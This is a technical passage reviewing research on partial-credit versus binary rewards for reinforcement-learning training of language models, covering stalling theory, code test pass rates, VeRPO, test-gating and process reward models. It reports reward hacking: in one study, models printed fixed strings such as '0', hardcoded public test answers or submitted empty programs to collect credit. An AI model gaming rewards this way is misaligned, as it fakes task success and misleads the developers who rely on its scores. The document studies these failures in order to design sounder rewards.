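Rewarding each step separately does not avoid this. If the trainer credits each step with all the rewards from that step onward, the bonuses credited to a step taken in state s add up to −Φ(s). That amount is fixed before the model chooses its next action, so it cannot favour one choice over another. The update, averaged over many attempts and before any normalization, is the same as with the binary reward alone.

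Shaping has a clearer benefit in methods that, unlike GRPO, store an estimate of future reward for each state or action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a proof by Wiewiora (2003) that when these estimates are kept in a table, adding the bonus is equivalent to filling in the table with the potentials before training. The agent then starts with informed guesses instead of zeros.

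In GRPO, partial credit helps on hard tasks because one failed attempt can score higher than another, but the guarantee requires all failed attempts to end up with the same total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* gives up the guarantee for one stage, leaving the potential above 0 at the end of an attempt to speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy. A pass-rate warm-up followed by a binary reward makes a similar trade-off (see "Deciding whether full success is too rare to learn from").

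### Stalling on half-right answers

Even a reward that ranks every strategy correctly can train a model to use the wrong one. Training changes the policy in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on what the model already tends to write. Shang and colleagues analysed this in a simplified setting with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers.

Each answer has a logit, a score that determines its probability: the higher its logit compared with those of the other answers, the more probable the answer. If changing one answer's logit has no direct effect on the others, each logit moves at the rate

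probability of the answer × advantage of the answer.

How strongly training reinforces an answer depends on the answer's advantage multiplied by its probability. The advantage is larger for answers with a higher reward, and the probability matters because a policy learns mostly from the answers it samples. Training can therefore reinforce a common answer with a small advantage much more strongly than a rare answer with a large one.

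Suppose a model gives a right answer with probability 0.01, a half-right answer with probability 0.30, and each of 690 wrong answers with probability 0.001. Partial credit rewards these answers with 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.16, so the advantage, which is the reward minus this average, is 0.84 for the right answer and 0.34 for the half-right one.

| | Right answer | Half-right answer |
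|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Push on the logit, partial credit | 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 | 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 |
| Initial change in probability, partial credit | −2.2% | +7.1% |
| Push on the logit, binary reward | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.30 × −0.01 = −0.003 |
| Initial change in probability, binary reward | +1.1% | −0.2% |

(The changes are relative to each answer's current probability, per unit of training time.)

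Under partial credit, the right answer has the highest reward, the largest advantage and a rising logit, yet it becomes less likely. Probabilities must sum to 1, so an answer becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. The half-right answer makes that average rise by about 0.031, while the right answer's logit rises by only 0.0084. Under the binary reward, the half-right answer gets the same reward as any other wrong answer, and the right answer becomes more likely from the start.

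This result depends on having several wrong answers. If a single wrong answer held the remaining 0.69, training would push it down so much that the right answer would gain too. With four or more equally likely wrong answers, the right answer loses at first.

The decline also reinforces itself. With these rewards, the half-right answer's advantage is half the difference between the total probability of the wrong answers and the probability of the right one, so it stays positive as long as wrong answers are more common than right ones. By the time the half-right answer reaches a probability of 0.90, the right answer has fallen to about 0.0016, less than a sixth of its starting value, and the push toward it is about 50 times weaker than the push toward the half-right answer.

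At that point partial credit has recreated the problem it was supposed to solve, because right answers are too rare to learn from. The share of 16-attempt groups containing at least one right answer has fallen from about 15 percent at the start to about 2.5 percent. Most groups still mix half-right and wrong answers, so updates continue, but they mainly reinforce the half-right answer.

Squaring the credit lowers the half-right answer's reward from 0.5 to 0.25, but it does not prevent this stall. The right answer still loses probability at first, only more slowly. It would gain probability from the start only if the half-right answer earned less than about 0.16. So a reward can put strategy A above strategy B and still steer the model away from the right answer.

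Developers can't predict from the variance of the starting model's rewards that the policy will settle on the half-right answer, either. That variance is six times higher with partial credit than without it (0.059 against 0.0099), which seems to support the common argument that partial credit provides more signal because its rewards are more varied. But Shang and colleagues point out that the variance collapses once the policy has settled on the half-right answer.

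Some partial credit is harmless in this analysis. An answer that earns less than the policy's current average reward has a negative advantage, so training generally does not make it more likely. For example, credit of 0.1 for valid syntax would not reinforce an answer once the average reward had reached 0.16. Too much credit for an answer that the model almost never gives also has little effect, because the answer's low probability keeps the update small. But this protection is limited, because the maximum probability that the proof allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

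### How long a stall can last

Shang and colleagues proved that partial credit can delay full success for an arbitrarily long time. They compared two rewards that are identical except that one gives a single half-right answer intermediate credit, while the other scores it the same as a wrong answer. Let p be the starting probability of the right answer. With partial credit, the time needed to reach near-perfect performance is at least a constant times p^(−14/13). Without it, the time is at most a constant times 1/p. The gap between these bounds grows without limit as p approaches 0.

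The proof follows the example above. The right answer keeps losing probability until the half-right answer has almost all of it. The policy then nearly always gives the half-right answer, so there is almost nothing to compare that answer with. The updates become tiny, and the policy is slow to move back to the right answer.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- There is one prompt, with one right answer, one half-right answer and a set of wrong answers that all earn the same.
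- Each logit moves independently of the others.
- Training uses the exact average update in infinitely small steps, so luck in sampling plays no part.
- The policy starts out almost committed to the half-right answer. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, that answer must begin at a probability of about 95 percent, and the right answer below roughly eight in a million.

The example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.30 therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem does not cover it. The proof establishes that there is no general limit on the delay, but it is a poor guide to how long a realistic delay would be. The exponents 14/13 and 1 are so close that, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the two bounds do not separate until p is below about 10⁻⁵⁹.

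Simulations suggest that the effect is much more common than these conditions imply. Shang and colleagues trained a small policy to choose among five answers. The reward was 1 for the right answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre answer started at a probability of 0.5 and the right one at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. In each case the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there, and it stalled for longer when the right answer started at a lower probability. When the reward for the mediocre answer was also −1, the policy moved directly to the right one. Both patterns also appeared when the researchers estimated the updates from sampled answers instead of calculating them exactly.

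### When half-right answers lead to right ones

In a real network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so training that makes one program more likely also affects similar programs. In the simplified model, each answer has a feature vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. The push on an answer then includes its own contribution plus the contribution of every other answer multiplied by the similarity between the two.

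This can reverse the result. Suppose the right and half-right answers in the worked example have a similarity of 0.5, on a scale where each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the wrong answers resemble neither. Under partial credit, the push on the right answer becomes 0.0084 + 0.5 × 0.102 = 0.0594, so its probability rises by 2.7 percent per unit of time instead of falling by 2.2 percent. Under the binary reward it rises by only 0.8 percent, because pushing down the half-right answer also pushes down the right one. Once the similarity exceeds about 0.31, the right answer's probability initially rises faster under partial credit than under the binary reward.

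Shang and colleagues proved that partial credit can help or hurt, depending on this similarity. When the similarity is positive and meets certain conditions on the sizes of the vectors, the half-right answer causes no comparable delay. If the two answers are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because without it the policy never makes the right answer more likely than the half-right one. When the similarity is negative, promoting the half-right answer suppresses the right one, which lengthens the delay. For some starting policies, the average reward then never rises above what the half-right answer earns, even though the network could represent a policy that almost always answers correctly.

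A program that passes eight tests out of ten may or may not be a step toward a correct one. A sound algorithm with a mistake in one boundary condition shares most of its text with the correct program, so making the model more likely to write it probably helps. A program that recognizes eight common inputs and returns stored answers shares very little with a general solution. Both earn 0.8, so a developer has to read samples of the failed programs to find out which kind is more common.

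### An experiment with two instructions

To test the stalling prediction on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 general prompts. They compared a reward of 0.5 for each instruction followed with a binary reward given only when the model followed both. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 96 attempts at each of 16 prompts per step.

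| Pair of instructions | 0.5 for each | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a verb; start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Learned only the easier instruction | Learned both in about half the runs, neither in the others |
| Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line | Learned both | Learned both |

In the first pair, the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other before training. When trained with partial credit, it settled on the half-right answer of following only the easier instruction. In the second pair, the starting probabilities were similar, and the choice of reward made little difference. The same two patterns appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct with other pairs of instructions.

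The first row doesn't clearly favor the binary reward, because a developer who chose it would have had roughly an even chance of getting a model that followed neither instruction. The outcome varied even between runs with the same random seed, because small differences in the order of calculations on graphics processors changed which responses the model sampled. Partial credit gave more predictable results, but its models reliably failed to follow both instructions. Two independent runs with the binary reward would have about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one model that followed both, but would take twice the compute of a single run.

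The large number of attempts, 1,536 per step, also helped the binary reward. With a tenth as many, more runs would probably fail.

A simple rule based on starting probabilities does not hold for every pair of instructions. Shang and colleagues report two other pairs for which Qwen3-1.7B was again much more likely to follow one instruction than the other before training. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a response that started with a verb and counted from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Partial credit taught the model both instructions for both pairs, while the binary reward did so for only one. The researchers often saw the binary reward fail when the chance of following both instructions was close to zero at the start.

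The instruction to start with a verb appears both in the pair where partial credit stalled and in one where it worked, so an easy instruction alone does not cause a stall. The second instruction in each pair may matter more. The multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 are the same for every prompt, so a few lucky responses could be enough to teach them, whereas following the alphabet constrains every word in every response. The researchers did not test this explanation.

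They also tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour. The results therefore show that stalling, equal performance and rescue by partial credit all occur in language models, but not how often. A large gap between the starting probabilities is a reason to suspect a stall. Before starting a long run, a developer who sees such a gap can train briefly with each reward, repeat the binary run at least once, and compare how often the model meets every requirement.

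## Paying for tests passed

Researchers have compared partial credit with a binary reward most directly on code. Training already runs every program through a list of tests, so two runs can use the same model, problems and tests and differ only in how they score the results. In these comparisons, rewarding the fraction of tests passed has mostly failed to beat a binary reward. Some modified versions have done so, but so far only in their designers' own experiments.

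### The pass rate against the binary reward

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 Python problems and tested them on 403 others, all from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives success rates on the test problems, in percent.

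| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt per problem, the two rewards were level in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the other. With 16 attempts per problem (pass@16), the binary reward led in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Partial credit should help most on hard problems, and that help would show up in pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeds.

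The lead is only seven to nine test problems, though. In the table's first comparison, the model trained with the binary reward solved 15 problems that the other model missed, and the other model solved 8 that it missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the pass-rate reward may have done slight harm or none. A large benefit is hard to reconcile with these results.

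The pass-rate reward did speed up early training. Under GRPO, it was clearly ahead in the early steps before the binary reward caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO, unlike RLOO, divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while full successes are scarce. A developer who stops a comparison early could therefore choose the pass rate because of a lead that would have disappeared with more training.

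The model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. Of the 3,521 training problems, both versions of the main model solved 2,650 at least once and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. A developer would want partial credit to help with the 774 problems that both versions failed, but rewarding the pass rate did not enable the model to solve them.

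Two variants of the reward did no better on the main model. One, modeled on the reward Xiaomi used for MiMo, gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4 percent at pass@1 and 55.3 percent at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and a binary reward for the remaining 512, and reached 40.6 and 57.8 percent. Using the binary reward throughout gave 40.6 and 57.6 percent.

The second result limits the case for a warm-up. In DELTA, a warm-up helped a model that had never solved any of the puzzles, but here it neither helped nor hurt a model that could already solve many of the problems.

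### Why a higher pass rate can be further from correct

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate gave little partial credit because programs tended to pass or fail all of a problem's tests together. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5 percent contained at least three different values, and 47.2 percent of the attempts in those groups scored between 0 and 1. Since the reward did separate failed programs from one another, they asked whether training on those differences made a correct program more likely.

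They used a gradient probe, which measures the immediate effect of a single update:

1. Take a problem on which all 16 attempts failed, and obtain a correct program for it from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
2. Calculate the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to this correct program.
3. Make one very small update from the 16 failed attempts, using their pass-rate advantages.
4. Calculate the logarithm again. If it has risen, the update moved the policy towards the correct program.

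The researchers ran the probe on 392 problems, with a policy from an early stage of pass-rate training. On most of them, the change in the probability of the correct program was close to zero. A binary reward would have produced no change at all, since every attempt failed. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the probability of the correct program rose noticeably under both the pass-rate and binary rewards, so the probe can detect progress.

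A near-zero total can be the sum of large effects that cancel out. For 20 of the problems, Li and colleagues repeated the probe with one attempt at a time. In many groups of attempts, some raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it.

In one of their examples, the task is to compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous integer and then divided it by each cell. It passed 84 percent of the tests but ran out of time on the others, and fixing it would have required a different method. Another program took a more promising approach and needed only a small correction, but its logical error made it pass fewer tests. Rewarding the pass rate therefore made the slow program more likely and the fixable one less likely.

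To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow or relied on tricks that suited the tests. The failed programs included both kinds on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of those (36.5 percent), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. On 57.4 percent of all 392 problems, training made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

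The 36.5 percent figure is fairly robust. It stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 57.4 percent figure is much less robust, falling to 41.9 percent when DeepSeek-R1 was not given the number of tests each program had passed, to 21.7 percent under stricter instructions, and to between 21.5 and 26.6 percent with GPT-5.4.

By these numbers, the pass rate also usually doesn't rank a harmful program above every helpful one. In nearly two thirds of the groups with both kinds of program, the best helpful program had a pass rate at least as high as the best harmful one. The probe can also miss progress. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and an update could bring the policy closer to one it would have written itself without making DeepSeek-R1's version more likely.

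Still, the analysis fits the training results. The stalling theorem describes a policy that gets stuck on one half-right answer. Li and colleagues found a milder effect, in which failed programs pulled the policy in different directions until fully successful programs dominated.

### Paying for code that only runs

A cruder form of partial credit did more damage. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in languages that are rare in training data, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. Their normal reward was binary, but in one experiment they also gave 0.2 to Lua programs that ran without an error and produced the wrong output. They trained two models this way and tested them on a version of LiveCodeBench and on 105 problems held out from the training collection.

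| Qwen3-4B writing Lua | LiveCodeBench version | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 | – |
| Binary reward | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for running, first model | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for running, second model | 20.16 | 15.62 |

(The paper's text calls the comparison model the Fortran one, but the scores in its table belong to the Lua model.)

The scores on the LiveCodeBench version are weaker evidence than they look. Two more runs with the binary reward and the same settings scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the ranges for the two rewards overlap. All of these models also scored well above the untrained model's 11 percent. The gap on the held-out problems is much wider, at 9 to 11 points, and the researchers saw its cause during training. The total reward from the 0.2 partial credit rose faster than the total from full successes. Many of the programs they inspected ignored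 the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and the model often called the result a "draft" answer.

On hard problems, printing a fixed string can earn more reward on average than a serious attempt. A program that prints "0" never crashes, so it always earns at least 0.2. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds with probability p, and half of the unsuccessful ones run without an error. A serious attempt then earns p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.2 on average, or 0.1 + 0.9p, which is less than 0.2 whenever p is below about 11 percent.

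A larger partial reward makes this worse. Under the same assumptions, a partial reward of 0.6, as in SecureCodeRL, would make the fixed string earn more reward as long as the success rate was below about 43 percent.

Rewarding programs for passing the tests the model could see did not work either. Competition problems usually come with a few public examples of input and output, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving credit to programs that passed only those. The models were very likely to exploit one or other of these rewards, by writing the public answers into the program or by submitting an empty one. The researchers decided against partial credit and kept the binary reward.

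This experiment applies to any reward that gives credit for valid syntax, for running or for the right output format. The danger is greatest when the model is certain to get that credit and could lose it by attempting the task. The experiment isn't direct evidence against rewarding the pass rate, because a program that prints "0" passes few tests on most problems.

### Correcting for the number of easy tests

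In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix a problem that Li and colleagues also observed, that a plain pass rate can do worse than a binary reward. They attribute it to the mix of tests, most of which were easy for Qwen3-8B even before training. On 53 percent of the problems in one large collection, more than 90 percent of the tests were each passed by over 80 percent of the model's programs. Training made the imbalance worse, as tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

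A test that every program passes has no effect on training, because it adds the same amount to every reward and computing the advantage subtracts that amount. Tests that most programs pass and a few fail are the problem. Each has little effect, but a hundred of them together can outweigh the few tests that are hard for the model.

The repair, called VeRPO, gives each test its own weight, recalculated for every group of attempts:

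weight of a test = exp(−2ρ) / N.

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. The numerator falls from 1 for a test that no program passes to about 0.14 for a test that every program passes. N is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. Each of the problem's tests adds between 0 and 1 to N, and adds more the closer its ρ is. Dividing by N makes a hundred tests with a similar ρ count together about as much as one. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

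In an example from the paper, a problem has 100 tests that 95 percent of programs pass and 10 tests that 20 percent pass. Two failed programs receive the following rewards:

| Reward | Passes 90 easy tests, no hard ones | Passes 50 easy tests, 5 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights exp(−2ρ), without dividing by N | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Full VeRPO weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

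There are ten times as many easy tests as hard ones, so extra weight for hard tests is not enough to change the order here. Dividing by N reverses the order, but it is less clear that the order should be reversed. The program in the last column fails half of the easy tests and might be a fragile guess that happens to suit some hard ones. Using the formula means assuming that passing rarely passed tests is the better sign of progress, and only training results can support that assumption.

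VeRPO also rewards full success separately. The trainer calculates one advantage from the partial credit and another from a success reward, then adds them. The success reward is 0 for failure and slightly below 1 for success. The trainer doesn't divide either advantage by the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested each ingredient on Qwen3-8B. The model had up to four tries at a problem and saw the test results after each try. The table gives success rates in percent on two of their benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces.

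| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate only | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| VeRPO weights only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's success reward only | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Success reward and pass rate | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Success reward and difficulty weights | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| Success reward and VeRPO weights | 33.07 | 40.44 |

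The full VeRPO method beat standard GRPO, which uses a binary reward, by 8.83 points on Codeforces, its largest gain on any benchmark. Only part of that gain came from partial credit. Without partial credit, VeRPO's success reward scored 34.68, which is 3.07 points above GRPO. One likely reason is that this reward shrinks by 5 percent with every try, so solving the problem early earns more. Adding a plain pass rate to the success reward raised the score by another 1.07 points, while adding the VeRPO weights instead raised it by 5.76.

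Across all benchmarks, the average gain was 3.12 points with four tries and 1.26 points with one. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.53 points on average. The calculation added about a tenth of a second to each training step.

Several differences could explain why this worked when the reweighting tested by Li and colleagues did not, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Li and colleagues sorted the tests for each problem into easy, medium and hard thirds. If nine tenths of the tests are easy, the "hard" third can be mostly easy tests, which then get extra weight meant for hard ones. Their method also had no equivalent of the division by N. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with the closest reward they tested, which used difficulty weights only. It did worse than a binary reward on three of five benchmarks, though better on Codeforces.

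Li and colleagues also based their weights on the pass rates of three models, measured in advance. VeRPO measures a test's difficulty during training from the attempts of the model being trained, so the test loses weight as the model learns to pass it.

The number of tries may matter as much as the formula. Li and colleagues gave the model one try per problem, and VeRPO's average advantage was also small with one try. When the model can revise its program, a better first draft is worth more because it can lead to a correct second one, and partial credit can reward that first draft.

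The separate success reward probably explains less, since VeRPO's weights beat the binary reward on all five benchmarks even without it. But adding it to the plain pass rate raised the Codeforces score from 29.41 to 35.75, so a developer who wants to keep a simple pass rate can fix much of its weakness by adding a success reward.

### Stopping the count at the first failure

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team from progressive point matching. Its trainer runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. A program that passes k of the n tests before failing one gets a reward of (k/n)². The team compared this reward with k/n and with a binary reward, using the same training data for each.

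| Qwen3-4B-2507 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary reward | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| k/n | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| (k/n)² | 70.40 | 61.57 |

The third row is surprising because unsquared partial credit beat the binary reward by 4 points or more, whereas Li and colleagues found no benefit from it. Squaring the partial credit added about another 2 points.

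Part of the explanation is that the model from the binary run learned very little. It finished only 0.15 points above the starting model on the newer set of problems. When both models could check and revise their answers up to 16 times, it did slightly worse than the starting model (61.43 against 62.07 percent).

Much of the training data was unusually hard to learn from with a binary reward. About 44 percent of the prompts contained one of the model's own failed programs and asked for a better one. In more than a quarter of those, nothing in the prompt indicated that the program was wrong, and Fu and colleagues say the model rarely corrected it in such cases. Each group also had 8 attempts, compared with 16 in Li and colleagues' experiment, which leaves more groups without a single success. The experiment is therefore closer to the conditions where partial credit is most likely to help.

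The reward is also stricter than a pass rate because it counts only the tests passed before the first failure, and how much stricter depends on the order of the tests. Suppose the slow program from the grid problem is run on 100 tests and fails the 16 largest. If the large tests come last, k is 84 and the squared reward is 0.71. If the tests come in random order, the program passes about five on average before the first failure, and k/n is about 0.05. A program that fails the first test gets no reward even if it passes the other 99.

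When a reward counts only the tests passed before the first failure, a developer can put large or tricky tests near the front to deny most of the credit to programs that handle only ordinary cases. But an arbitrary order can also give two equally good programs different scores by luck, and Fu and colleagues did not test different orders. They also did not compare their count with an ordinary pass rate, so the effect of stopping at the first failure remains unmeasured.

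### Withholding credit when old code breaks

Programming agents usually change existing software, so they can add the requested feature but break something that used to work, which can't happen in contest problems. When the reward is the share of all tests passed, passing new tests could make up for breaking old ones. If a project has 100 tests of existing behaviour and 12 of the new feature, an agent that passes all 12 and breaks 6 old tests scores higher than one that changes nothing.

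Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, removed this trade by setting the reward to 0 if any old test fails. Otherwise, the reward is the share of the new tests that the agent's code passes. Passing 3 of the 12 new tests earns 0.25 if all 100 old tests still pass, while passing all 12 but breaking one old test earns 0.

They used this reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The gate applied to the 1,000 tasks that involved changing an existing project. The other 700 required the model to produce a result in a command-line environment and had no old tests to protect. One pass through the tasks raised the model's score on all six outside benchmarks.

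| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

These results show that a recipe with gated partial credit can work well on a large model and realistic tasks. Mehta and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the partial credit or the gate, so we can't tell how much either contributed. A binary reward on the same tasks might have done as well. They argue for partial credit on the familiar grounds that a binary reward leaves many groups with no signal.

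Results on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing projects, give a reason to think that partial credit suits this kind of work better than it suits contest problems. The untrained model failed 83 tasks, but the median failed attempt still passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, and 84 percent of failed attempts broke nothing.

One of these tasks listed 20 requirements. The model built almost all of the feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests (88 percent). Moving the two functions would have completed the task. The slow program for the grid problem passed nearly the same share of its tests (84 percent) but was far from a correct solution. When most failed programs are unfinished versions of the right one, a higher pass rate means less work left. Li and colleagues studied only contest-style problems, where a single wrong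 idea can make a program wrong even if it passes most tests, and they list agents that work on software projects as an open question.

A weakness of counting tests is that requirements with more tests get a larger share of the reward. In the example, one of the 20 requirements had 16 of the 137 tests, and so 12 percent of the reward, while another might have only one test. A developer who knows which tests belong to which requirement can avoid this by averaging within each requirement first.

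A gate also turns partial successes back into zeros, so if every attempt in a group breaks an old test, the model learns nothing from that group. This loss is small here because the agent rarely breaks old code, but it could be large for an agent that does so more often. A developer should measure how often the starting model breaks old tests before adding a gate.

### Getting the tests right first

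Every reward in this section depends on the tests, but faulty tests harm some rewards more than others. If one test out of 100 expects the wrong answer, a correct program scores 0.99 under the pass rate and 0 under a binary reward. Under the binary reward, the problem then counts as unsolved however good the model becomes. This is a reason to use partial credit regardless of how hard the task is, but removing the problem from the training set is better than changing the reward.

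Luo, Tan and colleagues filtered the training problems for DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2025. They found that several popular collections of programming problems had missing or flawed tests, which gave misleading rewards and made training unstable. They ran an official solution to each problem and kept the problem only if the solution passed every test. The model trained on about 24,000 problems and improved from 53.0 to 60.6 percent on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues later took their 7,436 training problems from this filtered collection.

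Checking tests against an official solution can't show that they are too weak. If a problem has just three simple tests, a program that handles only those cases gets full credit under both the binary reward and the pass rate. Adding tests, especially of unusual cases, improves both rewards.

Tests that fail at random are a particular danger when a gate withholds the entire reward if any old test fails. If each of 100 old tests failed by accident once in 1,000 runs, about 10 percent of flawless attempts would earn nothing. Running the old tests many times on the unchanged project will find most of the unreliable ones.

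The model also shouldn't see the tests that determine its reward. The models in *Agnostics* wrote the expected answers to the public examples into their programs. Mehta and colleagues made this much harder by hiding the tests of the requested behaviour from the agent.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

A binary reward is the sensible default for problems that the model sometimes solves in one try. In the most careful comparison, it did at least as well as rewarding the pass rate, and it leaves fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem. The case for a different reward is stronger when the model can revise its work, when full successes are scarce, or when most failed programs are nearly complete versions of correct ones.

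| Design choice | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward instead of a plain pass rate | Equal or better in four comparisons by Li and colleagues; better on three of five benchmarks in Wang and colleagues | RefineRL's unsquared partial credit beat a binary reward |
| Pass rate first, then binary | No gain on ordinary problems; a large gain in DELTA, where the model started with no successes | One ordinary model tested |
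| No payment for code that only runs | Two models in *Agnostics* learned to print fixed strings | One language and one size of payment |
| Separate reward for full success alongside the pass rate | Raised the Codeforces score from 29.41 to 35.75 in Wang and colleagues | The success reward did almost as well alone (34.68) |
| Weights that correct for the number of easy tests | Up to 8.83 points over a binary reward in Wang and colleagues | Much smaller average gain with one try; no independent replication |
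| Squared count of tests before the first failure | 6 points over a binary reward in RefineRL | The binary run barely learned; depends on test order |
| Zero reward for breaking old tests | Part of a recipe that improved all six benchmarks in Mehta and colleagues | No comparison without the gate |

The score differences between some of these rewards are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same reward. In *Agnostics*, three runs with identical settings ranged from 19.87 to 23.00 percent. A developer comparing two rewards on a new task should train at least two or three models with each, and should not treat a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs as evidence that one reward is better.

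## Paying for correct steps, near misses and rubric items

Many tasks have no set of tests from which to count passes. A maths problem has a single final answer, and a search query or an essay may have no answer key. Partial credit then has to come from judging whether each step of a solution is sound, how close a wrong answer came, or how many items on a checklist a text satisfies. Another language model usually makes that judgment, and its mistakes affect the reward used to train the policy.

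### Two uses for step scores

Process supervision means giving feedback on the steps of a solution as well as on its final answer. Uesato and colleagues studied it on maths word problems in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgments of single steps across 12,000 problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that feedback on steps works better than feedback on final answers alone. It adds that researchers have mostly used step scores to choose among finished solutions, and less often as a training reward.

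To choose among finished solutions, a developer samples several and keeps the one with the highest score. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, worked out what a scorer's mistakes cost in this setting. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, and suppose the scorer accepts every correct solution but also a share α of the wrong ones. However many solutions the developer samples, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

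p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, this limit is 45 percent. A scorer that rejects half of the correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one has a limit of 100 percent, though it needs more samples.

This asymmetry is much weaker in training. A rejected correct solution gets the same low reward as a wrong one, so GRPO makes it less likely too. If the scorer rejects a share β of correct solutions and accepts a share α of wrong ones, correct solutions earn 1 − β on average and wrong ones earn α. The difference, 1 − α − β, shrinks equally with either kind of mistake.

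But wrongly accepted solutions carry an extra danger in training. If the scorer reliably accepts one kind of wrong solution, the policy learns to produce more of that kind, so the scorer's error rate from before training no longer applies.

### Three ways to combine step scores

Suppose a solution has five steps. The first two are right, the third contains a fatal error, and the last two follow correctly from the wrong result. The table gives invented scores for each step, along with the chance that the policy would still reach the right answer continuing from that point.

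| Step | Score | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3 (error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

**Summing** the wrong solution's step scores gives 3.75. A correct solution with five steps, each given an uncertain score of 0.70, gets only 3.50, so the wrong solution ranks higher. Summing also gives the model an incentive to add steps, since each one raises the total. Averaging removes that incentive, but the wrong solution still ranks higher (0.75 against 0.70).

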